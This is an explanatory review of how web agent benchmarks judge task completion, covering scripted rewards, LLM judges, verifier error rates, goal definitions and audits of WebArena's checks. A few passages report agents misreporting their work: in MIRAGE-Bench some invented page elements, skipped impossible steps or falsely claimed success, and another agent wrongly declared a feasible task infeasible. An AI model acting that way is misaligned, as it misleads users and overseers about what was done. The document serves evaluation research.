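# Did the web agent do what the user asked? Rewards, success endpoints, traces and judge verdicts as evidence of task completion

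## How web agents are run and scored

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser for a person, such as looking up a fare, changing a customer record or placing an order. A large language model (LLM), often one that reads images as well as text, chooses each click and keystroke. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Developers train new agents on runs that a scoring method has marked as good. Both need to know whether the agent did what the user asked.

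Researchers rarely observe directly whether a web agent did what the user asked. They infer it from a number that a script computes, from the page or database record that the agent left behind, from a recording of the run, or from the opinion of another language model that has read the recording. Any of these can make a failed run look successful or a successful run look failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score is the output of a pipeline and not a direct observation of what an agent can do. Errors can enter when researchers write the task, record the run, score it or report the result.

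### One run, step by step

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop writes, "Order one blue kettle for under $30, delivered to my home address, and nothing else." The shop sells a $27 kettle in blue or red. The customer's account has a home address and an office address, and the checkout page offers a protection plan for a few dollars more.

Before the agent can start, some software has to put the browser in place. BrowserGym, an open-source toolkit that gives many benchmarks the same interface, does this with a setup routine. As Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues describe it in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), the routine typically logs in, creates any records the task needs, opens the starting page and returns the instruction. Then a loop begins:

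1. The agent receives the instruction and an observation of the current page: a screenshot, the page's structure, or both. The structure comes either as the document object model (DOM), which is the full tree of elements behind the page, or as the accessibility tree, a shorter version that keeps the role and text of each useful element, such as a button labelled "Add to Cart".
2. The model writes an action, often after a few lines of reasoning. It can click an element, type into a box, scroll, go back or open an address.
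3. The software carries out the action in the browser. Either the page changes or the action fails, and BrowserGym puts the error message of a failed action into the next observation so that the agent can correct itself.
4. The agent reads the new observation and acts again, until something ends the run.

For the kettle, that means searching, opening the product page, picking blue, adding one to the cart, choosing the home address at checkout, leaving the protection plan alone, placing the order and reporting back.

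Usually the agent ends the run. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 812 tasks. Agents on this benchmark finish with a "stop" action, which includes an answer if the task requires one. The prompt instructs the agent to issue this action "when you believe the task is complete", so it shows only that the agent believes it has finished. WebArena caps runs at 30 steps, and the experiments in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cap them at 15. WebArena also halts an agent that repeats one action more than three times on the same observation or produces three invalid actions in a row.

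BrowserGym also lets the task's code end the run. After every action, it calls a validation routine that returns a reward (a number for scoring or training) and a flag indicating whether the task is over. In the toolkit's toy example, the agent must find the year of Einstein's birth. The routine checks only whether the agent's latest message contains "1879", so "Some time between 1879 and 1890" would pass.

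Meanwhile the software saves a trace, which many researchers call a trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence that alternates between an observation and the agent's reasoning and action, ending with an observation. Each observation contains the screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree. A trace can hold more than the agent's input did. WebVoyager's agent, for instance, keeps only the three latest observations in its input, while the software saves screenshots throughout. A trace of this kind covers only the browser's side, so when the shop's server writes a new row into its order database, that row is not in the trace unless a page displays it.

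The benchmark's code, a separate language model or a person scores the agent's run, but the agent often decides when the scoring happens. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 11 replicas of well-known consumer sites. When the agent signals that it has finished, this triggers the capture of the site's state for scoring.

### Test sites and live websites

Which checks are possible depends mostly on who controls the website.

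Researchers who run WebArena host its websites themselves. Zhou and colleagues built a working shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system from open-source software, and packaged each with its database in a Docker image, a self-contained copy that runs on any suitable machine. A scoring script can therefore query the database, call the site's programming interface or read an element of a page. Researchers can also replace a used copy with a fresh one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

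Resetting the site between agents matters as much as checking its state afterwards. If an earlier agent has already bought a blue kettle on the same account, a script that looks for a blue-kettle order will find one whatever the next agent does. BrowserGym restores WebArena's sites between agents for this reason. It also has to run some tasks before others, because one task can spoil the data that another relies on. This ordering limits WebArena to two to four tasks in parallel.

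REAL keeps the state of each replica in the browser's local storage. Its code compares the state before and after the run and tests the difference against stored expectations. An LLM judge grades any text answer. If a task asks for both a change and an answer, both have to pass.

None of this is available on a live website. WebVoyager's 643 tasks run on 15 real sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, and an outside researcher can't read Amazon's order table or reset it to an earlier state. Garg and colleagues add that the data and page designs keep changing, that nobody outside the company can make a product go out of stock to test how the agent responds, and that any purchase the agent makes spends real money.

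Stored answers also become outdated. He and colleagues could give only 22.3% of their tasks a "golden" answer, meaning a full list of acceptable responses that should stay correct in the short term. For the rest, they recorded only possible answers, because the task was open-ended, had too many valid answers to list or depended on changing information such as today's ticket price. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, WebCanvas, that 12% of a sample of live-site tasks expired within a year. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built tasks that involve collecting large amounts of information from shop pages. They used WebArena's sites because real product listings and review counts change too often to score against.

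Many sites try to keep bots out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and *TimeWarp* (2026) expects such measures to become more restrictive. WebVoyager leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA to reach their content. That would exclude the kettle order, because the agent has to log in to use the saved home address. *Surfer 2* (2025) ran WebVoyager's tasks through rotating proxies to avoid blocks and used Bing for every task that depended on Google, so its results and the original ones are not strictly from the same test.

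Live benchmarks have no database to query and few fixed answers, so a person or a model judges the recording of each run. He et al. showed human evaluators all the screenshots and actions. They also used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, as a cheaper judge, and gave it the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots. The *Surfer 2* team took a majority vote over three calls to a later model, GPT-4o, each with the last five screenshots. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) gives changing websites as the main reason automatic verification is hard on live benchmarks.

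Some benchmarks do not fit the division between self-hosted and live sites. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, runs on demonstration copies of ServiceNow, a commercial platform for business workflows. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) puts it in a separate class, remotely hosted. The vendor owns the software, but scripts can still check its records and fields, so access to the state matters more than who hosts it. Offline datasets such as Mind2Web are neither self-hosted nor live. They store pages and human action sequences, and score an agent by whether it picks the recorded next step. The agent's actions are never carried out, so there is no outcome to check.

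*WebPageBench* (2026) objects that even benchmarks that host their own sites check only the state that remains when a run ends. An agent that adds the protection plan and then removes it leaves the same cart as one that never added it. The paper proposes a mock site that logs every action as a typed event, so that a script can test the events. WebArena defines its reward over the whole sequence of actions and states, but its worked example of a forum post checks only the latest post in the final state.

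### The four signals

Four kinds of evidence come out of all this.

| Signal | Who or what produces it | From what evidence | What it directly establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The benchmark's scoring code, sometimes with a language model inside it | The agent's answer, a web address, a page element or a database record, set against a stored expectation | The tested values matched the expectation when the code ran |
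| Success endpoint | The website (a confirmation page, a success response, a matching final state) or the agent (its own "done") | The site's processing of the agent's actions, or the agent's reading of its own run | The run reached that page or state, or the agent claimed to have finished |
| Trace | The recording software | Screenshots, page structure, actions and agent text at each step | What the browser showed at the recorded moments, and what the agent did and wrote |
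| Judge verdict | A separate language model | The instruction plus whatever part of the trace the model receives | That model, given that prompt and that evidence, classed the run as a success or a failure |

All four signals can look good even when the user didn't get what they asked for, because that outcome is not among the entries in the last column. Suppose the shop's checkout page selects the office address by default, and the agent leaves it there even though it is the wrong address. A script that tests only for an order of one blue kettle returns full reward. The confirmation page appears, and the agent writes that it has finished. The trace contains a screenshot of the office address if the agent scrolled that far, but an LLM judge may not receive that screenshot.

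Garg and colleagues saw a real agent do something close to this on their replica of Amazon. The agent had to put two items in the cart but clicked the wrong button for the second. It then checked out with only one item, wrongly assuming the task was complete.

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a trace contains no decision about whether the run succeeded, so something has to read it and decide. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a goal and a trace and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The word is useful more broadly for any script, model or mixture of the two that decides whether a run succeeded.

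### Measuring how often a verifier is right

To measure a verifier's error rate, researchers need a more reliable source of truth, which in practice is human judgment. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 traces from five benchmarks. On the traces that a second expert also labelled, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so the human labels are not fully reliable either.

Suppose human reviewers have established the truth about 100 invented runs of the kettle task, and a verifier has judged the same runs.

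| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal met | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Goal not met | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these cells:

- The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the verifier accepts: 6 of 60, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of truly successful runs that it rejects: 10 of 40, or 25%.
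- Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded: 30 of 36, or 83%.
- Recall is the share of truly successful runs that it accepts: 30 of 40, or 75%. It always equals one minus the false negative rate.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between verifier and reviewers after subtracting what chance would produce.

Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. The verifier and reviewers agree on 84 of the 100 runs, so observed agreement is 0.84. If the verifier had accepted 36% of runs at random, it would have matched the reviewers with probability 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.528. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or about 0.66. The correction matters because a verifier that rejected every run would agree with the reviewers 60% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

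Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. If a weaker agent succeeds in only 20 of 100 runs, this verifier accepts 15 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures, and its precision drops from 83% to 65%. About a third of the accepted runs are then failures, and a new model trained on those runs learns from them too. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure with this use in mind.

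These quantities are also easy to confuse. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures, and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded and the checker had missed it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. The 10.7% is a share of rejected runs, whereas a false negative rate is a share of successful runs. In the invented table, the first would be 10 of 64, or 16%, and the second 25%. The audit included no accepted runs, so it can't measure false positives, as Dong and colleagues point out. Lù and colleagues labeled both accepted and rejected runs. They put the recall of the benchmarks' own scripted checks at 55.9%, which means that the scripts rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts counted as successes.

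A judging method's agreement with humans on one set of tasks may not hold on another. WebVoyager's GPT-4V judge matched human verdicts on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. When Rosset and colleagues ran the same method with GPT-4o on 140 traces from a different agent and benchmark, kappa was 0.31 and the false positive rate was 45%.

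## What counts as completing the user's goal

Every one of these error rates assumes that the reviewers know which runs met the goal, so they need a definition. An agent has completed the user's goal if, when the run ends, the state of affairs the user asked for holds, the agent has kept to the user's constraints, and it has made no lasting changes that the user didn't want. That breaks down into four parts:

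- The primary intent is the main thing the user wanted done or found out. Here, the customer wants a kettle on order.
- Explicit constraints are the conditions in the instruction: one kettle, blue, under $30, delivered to the home address.
- Implied constraints are conditions the user left out because almost anyone would assume them, for example that the kettle is new.
- The last part is the absence of side effects, meaning lasting changes that the user didn't ask for.

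All four have to hold. Variants of the kettle order show how each can fail.

| What the agent did | What went wrong | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|
| Left the blue kettle in the cart | Primary intent: nothing is on order | No |
| Ordered the kettle in red | Explicit constraint on colour | No |
| Sent the blue kettle to the office | Explicit constraint on address | No |
| Ordered a used blue kettle | Implied constraint on condition | No |
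| Ordered the right kettle with the protection plan | Side effect, which also breaks "nothing else" | No |
| Ordered the same kettle from another shop at the same price | Possibly nothing | Usually yes |

Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who wants a restaurant table doesn't mind which booking site the agent uses, unless they say so. By the same reasoning, the agent could buy the kettle from another shop. But if it had to open a new account there, that account is a side effect.

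Researchers disagree about whether a run that adds an unrequested protection plan counts as a success. Rosset and colleagues fail the run, using an unrequested warranty as their example of something users would not forgive. Lù and colleagues ask their annotators about success and side effects separately, so the same run could count as a success with a side effect. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also separate the two, rating successful runs on an "alignment" scale where a lasting, unrequested change scores zero. A success rate that counts such runs as successes will be higher than one that doesn't, even if both sets of reviewers saw the same thing.

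Implied constraints carry the opposite risk: a reviewer can invent conditions the user never had in mind. Rosset and colleagues found this in checklists that a language model had written. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early checklist also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 of 9 points and failed under that checklist, but scored 5 of 6 and passed under one limited to what the user had asked for.

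### Outcome judgment and process score

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase proposed giving every run two separate marks. The outcome judgment is a yes or no on whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The process score grades how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, whatever the result.

Their test for the outcome is "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The reviewer judges the end state from the position of the person who gave the instruction.

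The process score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry a maximum number of points:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

The result lies between 0 and 1. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a process success when they need a yes or no. A criterion is applicable unless it depends on a condition that turned out to be false. In one of their examples, the user asks what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, and wants to be told if there are no flights. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether direct flights exist and 4 for reporting the seat price. The agent earned 2, 7 and 1, for a total of 10 out of 13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the seat-price criterion would have been excluded from both the points earned and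 the points available, and the agent could have scored 9 out of 9 without reporting a price.

The process score also penalizes an agent only once for each mistake. Another user asked for the net worth of whichever member of Nsync or the Backstreet Boys has the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

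A good process score is therefore weak evidence that the user got what they wanted. Rosset and colleagues used an automatic verifier to judge 597 runs by a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. It counted 63.5% of the runs as process successes but only 39.9% as outcome successes. The exact gap depends on the verifier's accuracy.

Part of the gap comes from obstacles on the website. Rosset and colleagues deduct process points for controllable failures but not for uncontrollable ones. Uncontrollable failures include CAPTCHAs, discontinued products, closed businesses, sold-out dates and searches with no result that fits every condition. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, making up information and ignoring a filter that would have helped. The classification depends partly on the agent's effort and on what the user supplied. A login wall is uncontrollable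 only if the agent has no credentials, and an agent that gives up after one failed attempt is at fault.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop puts a CAPTCHA in front of the checkout, and the agent can't pass it and tells the customer so. The agent hasn't ordered the kettle, so it has not met the goal, but it isn't to blame. Rosset and colleagues would give this run full process credit but count the outcome as a failure. If the agent found another way to complete the order, they would count the outcome as a success.

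Sun and colleagues likewise fail a persistently blocked run "even if the agent behaved logically". But they automatically filtered out runs with persistent blocks before anyone labelled the data, so that failures would reflect the agent's performance. Their runs came from web, mobile and desktop agents. The filtering is reasonable for studying agents, but a success rate on the remaining runs will overstate how often people on the live web get what they asked for.

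The same applies when an item is out of stock. If the blue kettle has sold out and the agent reports this, the customer gets no kettle, but the agent is not at fault. If the agent orders the red one without telling the customer, the failure becomes controllable. If the customer had written "or white if blue has sold out", a white kettle would meet the goal.

When an agent correctly reports that a task is impossible, whether it has met the user's goal depends on what the user asked for. If a customer wants to order a blue kettle and the shop has never sold one, a truthful report leaves the goal unmet, though the agent is not to blame. But if the customer asks whether the shop sells blue kettles, answering "no" meets the goal. The AirAsia user also asked for a report if there were no flights, so correctly reporting that there were none would meet the goal.

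Some researchers deliberately set impossible tasks and give agents credit for reporting the problem. Responding correctly to an impossible task is worth measuring, but it is different from completing the task. Agents often respond badly. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), they could report that a task was infeasible or message the user, but some invented page elements, skipped the impossible steps or claimed success. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing software tools that the agents needed. Even the best of nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5% of these tasks.

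*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, separates completed tasks, incomplete tasks, and tasks where the agent stopped harmlessly because it had no safe way to finish. Its designers decide whether each task is feasible before running any agent, so a weak agent's failure can't cause a feasible task to be labelled infeasible. Web benchmarks could use both the third label and the advance feasibility check, since an agent's own report can be wrong. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that found the travel time the user wanted, then reported the task as infeasible.

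An ambiguous instruction leaves the reviewer unsure what the goal was. For example, if delivery costs $5, "under $30" could apply to the $27 kettle or to the whole order. Rosset and colleagues count a request for missing information as a successful outcome, and they fail an agent that makes a wrong assumption. Asking may well be best, but under the four-part definition the goal stays unmet until the customer replies and the agent places the order.

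The same problem arises when an agent stops just before paying. Rosset and colleagues pass an agent that stops at this "critical point" if the user hasn't given permission to go further. Their rubric for a task that ends "then buy it on Amazon" gives points only for progress up to the purchase. Lù and colleagues, by contrast, fail an agent that put a box of cereal in the cart when the user had asked it to buy one. Readers who compare success rates on shopping tasks need to know which rule the reviewers followed.

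Rosset and colleagues accept harmless rounding, such as $6 for $5.95, because few users would care. An early version of their verifier failed runs over trivial faults, such as not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit. A later revision added the question of whether a reasonable user would call the output useful. The tolerance for rounding applies to how the agent reports a number, not to the limits the user sets, so a $30.40 kettle doesn't satisfy a request for one under $30.

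The agent can fail to complete the goal without being at fault in the cases of the CAPTCHA, the login wall without credentials, the sold-out item and the truly impossible order. A wrong guess about an ambiguous instruction is harder to excuse if the agent could have asked the user.

### How far people agree

Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators through Browserbase to label 106 live-web runs by Fara-7B, a small agent. The annotators first practised on 10 runs with reference answers, and they could see the rubric. They judged each run once on their own and again after reading the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, an automatic verifier built by Rosset and colleagues. Lù and colleagues measured agreement only on the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs. Sun and colleagues had three people label each of 1,128 runs.

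In two other papers, annotators answered narrower questions. For *EverydayBench* (2026), two annotators scored 72 individual rubric components and judged whether web pages supported 90 of the agents' claims. For *Hippo* (2026), two annotators read 200 WebArena runs that the benchmark's evaluator had accepted and judged whether each success was genuine or due to chance.

| Question | Source | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
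|---|---|---|---|
| Did the outcome succeed? | Rosset and colleagues, before and after seeing the verifier | 79.6%, then 82.5% | kappa 0.57, then 0.53 |
| Did the process succeed? | Same runs, before and after | 72.8% both times | kappa 0.45, then 0.40 |
| Is the rubric score at least 0.8? | Same runs, before only | 68.9% | kappa 0.36 |
| Did the run succeed? | Lù and colleagues | 89.3% | — |
| Did the run succeed? | Sun and colleagues | 83.3% per pair | alpha 0.797 |
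| How many points does this component earn? | *EverydayBench* | — | kappa 0.642 |
| Does the page support the claim? | *EverydayBench* | — | kappa 0.810 |
| Was the accepted success genuine? | *Hippo* | 97.5% | kappa 0.95 |

People agree less about process than about outcome, which makes sense, since judging whether each step was reasonable takes more discretion.

In Rosset and colleagues' data, raw agreement on the outcome rose after the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell. This is probably because most of the changed judgments went from success to failure, and when both annotators mark more runs as failures, they agree more often by chance. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives a rise from about 53% to 63%.

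Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement between annotators but no kappa. Their experts counted 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena test runs as successes. If both annotators accepted about that share, kappa would be roughly 0.78, well above the 0.57 in Rosset and colleagues' data.

Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two annotators. For yes-or-no labels with 83.3% pairwise agreement, the standard formula gives at most about 0.67, so that lower figure is safer to compare with the kappas.

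Agreement between two annotators doesn't guarantee that another team would accept their labels. Rosset and colleagues had an expert apply their stricter outcome guidelines to 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successes, and the expert rejected 8. They call this a false positive rate of 0.27, but it is the share of accepted runs that the expert rejected. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The stricter guidelines may not explain all eight rejections. In the example they print, the user asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot and the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot, so the original success label looks like a plain mistake.

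### Is there one right answer?

A sceptic could say that there is no "actual" completion to measure, only people's differing opinions of it. *Emergence WebVoyager* gives some support for this. Annotators can disagree about whether a recipe is "high-rated". An agent asked to "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing" might be finished once it has run the search, or only once it has presented a paper. People can disagree even about factual questions. NeurIPS, an AI conference, had a secondary venue in Mexico City in 2025, and Rosset and colleagues wonder whether an agent may leave it out when a user asks where the conference is being held.

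The reply is that many cases are clear and a written definition can settle the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the red kettle. "Under $30" may or may not include delivery, but the task writer can specify which in a few words.

The agreement figures support a modest version of the sceptic's view, because they show that written guidance doesn't guarantee agreement. In Rosset and colleagues' data, two people who reviewed the same run disagreed about the outcome about one time in five, even with a rubric and some practice.

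But much of the disagreement seems to come from annotators missing details. One of their annotators gave credit to an agent that found a list of Brooklyn maps, and later noticed that the agent never gave the list to the user. The same annotator had accepted an agent's choice of the cheapest used Porsche, although the search results showed a cheaper one. A second look settles mistakes like these, however one defines success. However, the annotators took their second look after reading a machine's verdict, and 33 of the 34 outcome judgments they changed moved towards it, so some of the changes could be due to deference.

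Sun and colleagues provide better evidence for the reply, because two senior reviewers settled most of the disputed runs by discussion. The three annotators had agreed unanimously on 75% of runs. Of the other 282, the reviewers discarded 109 because of remaining quality problems. However, Sun and colleagues had already cut about 1,500 draft instructions to 800, partly to remove ambiguous ones. Real users' requests don't go through that screening, so people would probably agree less about them.

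The higher agreement on narrow questions in *EverydayBench* and *Hippo* also fits the reply, although different people judged different material. None of these figures come from a direct test, which would give the same runs to annotators with and without a written definition. On balance, the figures count against the claim that there is nothing to measure, but they don't show how much of the remaining disagreement a better definition would remove.

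A definition can also produce consistent labels that miss what a particular user wanted. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a simulated user who had the full request separated successful from failed outputs better than outside raters did. The "reasonable user" in Rosset and colleagues' test stands in for the actual user, as those raters did. If the kettle customer meant $30 including delivery, a reviewer who sees only the instruction cannot know that.

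## Rewards computed by scripted checks

A benchmark that computes its reward with a script has to turn the user's goal into values that code can compare. WebArena does this with five checks. Exact match, required substring and fuzzy match test the answer that the agent gives when it stops, while address match and the page-element check test the website. According to *Beyond Browsing* (2024), questions get an answer check, tasks that change something get a check of the site's state, and requests to find a page get an address match.

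The person who writes a task also stores the expected values, so each check is only as accurate as that person's guess about what a successful run will look like.

### WebArena's five checks

One WebArena question is about how long a route takes, and its stored answer is 63 minutes. The invented replies below show how each of the three answer checks would treat such a question.

Exact match compares the whole reply with the stored answer. If the stored answer is "63 minutes", it wrongly rejects "1 hour 3 minutes". WebArena reduces this problem by expecting answers in a standard format. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong reply, but it does when the stored answer is wrong. If the task writer misread the map and the route takes 73 minutes, the check accepts "63 minutes" and rejects "73 minutes". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*,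 note that two people annotated WebArena's answers but that the benchmark has no mechanism to guarantee the answers were correct.

A required-substring check accepts any reply that contains the stored text. It passes "The drive takes 63 minutes", which exact match would reject, but it still rejects "1 hour 3 minutes". It also accepts "163 minutes" and "I could not confirm that it takes 63 minutes", because both contain the characters "63 minutes". Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in WebArena, where the check ignores the rest of the reply, including a "not" in front of the stored text. A reply that offers several durations can pass if one of them is right, although the user still doesn't know how long the route takes.

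In a fuzzy match, a language model judges whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. "1 hour 3 minutes" should now pass. But the model might also accept "about an hour", which is too vague for a user who needs the exact time, or reject "63 minutes by the toll road" because of the extra detail.

Zhu and colleagues document a worse case. Some WebArena tasks are impossible and have "N/A" as their stored answer, and the grading model accepts an empty reply to these tasks. The user gets no reply when the agent should have reported that the task can't be done. By their assessment, an agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. In their main findings, they fault the benchmark for not validating the grading model's judgment, but in their detailed checklist they credit it with a quantitative evaluation of the model's accuracy.

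Some researchers also change this part of the scoring. For its WebArena results, *Surfer 2* used a vote across five GPT-4.1 calls to judge whether the output was correct. Two published WebArena success rates may therefore be based on different checks.

Address match compares the address of the final page with a stored one. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a repaired version of the benchmark, describes a run that this check wrongly accepts. The agent is asked to retrieve some data but misunderstands and only opens the page that holds it. The original WebArena passes the run because that is the right page. The check can also wrongly reject a run when a site has two routes to the same content. An agent asked to show all the blue kettles could filter the kettle category by colour or search for "blue kettle". Both pages may list the same products at different addresses,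 and the task writer may have stored only one.

In the page-element check, a script looks for expected content in a chosen part of a page. After the kettle order, it might open the latest order and look for one blue kettle. It would accept an order that also includes the protection plan, unless the task writer tested for extras. Zhu and colleagues criticize WebArena's state checks for looking only at the parts of the site that the task was supposed to change.

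The page-element check can also read the wrong part of the page. Suppose the customer wants the courier to leave the kettle with a neighbour, and the agent writes this in the order comments. A script that reads only the delivery-instructions field rejects the run. Redesigned pages cause the same problem on live sites. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which lowered one agent's measured success in that section by 28 percentage points. WebArena's own sites don't change in this way.

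### How often scripts reject successful runs

Dong and colleagues measured wrong rejections in their July 2026 audit of 150 runs with failing scores. They took 57 runs from OSWorld and 93 from the collection that Lù and colleagues assembled from web benchmarks. Every run included screenshots, actions and reasoning.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently gave each run one of four labels: the agent had really failed, the agent had succeeded but the script had missed it, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These included all 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or why the agent had failed, plus 30 where they agreed. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues kept the label both models had chosen.

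| Benchmark | What the script checks | Runs audited | Agent had succeeded | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena, a version with image-based tasks | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
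| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench, questions about the open web | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. All five WebArena errors came from text matching. In one, it rejected the agent's correct list of the five posts, out of the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book. The AssistantBench errors came from dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, so a better answer check would not have fixed them. Most OSWorld errors came from scripts missing valid solutions that the task writers hadn't anticipated. One OSWorld task was broken because it required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

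WorkArena's scripts rejected no successes in 24 runs, possibly because of what they check. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe them as database queries and code that looks for specific actions on the page. A database field usually has one correct value, so a script has fewer correct forms to recognize than when it checks an answer written as a sentence. But 24 runs are too few to show that WorkArena's scripts never reject a success. The standard 95% interval is 0% to 14% for WorkArena and 10% to 42% for WebArena. Dong and colleagues warn against treating the figures for single benchmarks as calibrated estimates.

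The overall figure of 15.3% also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet found wrong verdicts in 7.7% and one of the human groups found them in 20.2%. That set was unusually hard because it included every run on which the two models disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 missed successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet identified 6 instead of 10.

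### The human review of WebArena-Lite

A second audit, from October 2026, covers a single benchmark more thoroughly: WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) calls it "quality-controlled" and infers that many of the original tasks can't be done because people completed only 78% of them. But people also fail at tasks that are possible, so the completion rate isn't enough to support that conclusion.

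*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings. The agent could take at most 15 or 25 actions, with or without a guide to the steps that similar tasks require. It kept a structured memory of its progress in all four settings. People then reviewed every run that WebArena's scripts had marked as failed.

The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had done the task. They accepted equivalent answer formats, harmless extra text and a different order if the task hadn't specified one. They also corrected runs in which the agent had made the right change but the script had not detected it. They did not accept half-finished forms, answers that no page supported, or the agent's own statement that it had finished. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a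 sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers left the result as a failure.

| Setting | Successes by script | Successes after review | Recovered | Share of reviewed successes that the script missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 | 58 | 9 (5.45 points) | 15.5% |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 | 61 | 12 (7.27 points) | 19.7% |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 | 57 | 14 (8.49 points) | 24.6% |
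| 25 actions, with guide | 51 | 63 | 12 (7.27 points) | 19.0% |
| All four | 192 | 239 | 47 | 19.7% |

If every run that the scripts accepted was a real success, the last column is the false negative rate, and the scripts missed about one success in five. That rate is less than half the 44.1% implied by Lù and colleagues' data, which cover other agents and several benchmarks.

The 47 recovered successes are 10% of the 468 rejected runs. Dong and colleagues found 21.7% in their WebArena sample, but that sample had only 23 runs, so the two results are just about compatible.

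The corrections also change the apparent effect of longer runs. Without the guide, the agent appeared to have six fewer successes with a limit of 25 actions than with a limit of 15. After the review, the difference was one success. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so even the larger difference could be noise.

### Wrong acceptances

Both audits reviewed only recorded failures, so neither could find a run that a script had wrongly accepted. Such a review can raise a success rate but not lower it. For their best setting, Gan and colleagues added 12 successes to the 51 that the scripts had accepted, for a total of 63. If 5 of those 51 were really failures, the true number would be 58.

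A state check can wrongly credit a run with changes left over from the previous one. Gan and colleagues report that at least one task may have started with such changes.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2% because it uses substring checks and a language model as a judge. If these are percentage points, the upper end is close to the smallest correction in Gan and colleagues' table, so the two kinds of error could nearly cancel out for some agents. The success rate would then look about right, even though some tasks would be wrongly marked as solved and others wrongly marked as failed.

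### What WebArena Verified changed

Correcting scores by hand is slow, and reviewers have to repeat the work for every new agent. In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) repaired the checks instead. They audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed scoring rules that didn't match the task. The released software, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), keeps WebArena's websites but no longer uses substring checks or a language model to score answers.

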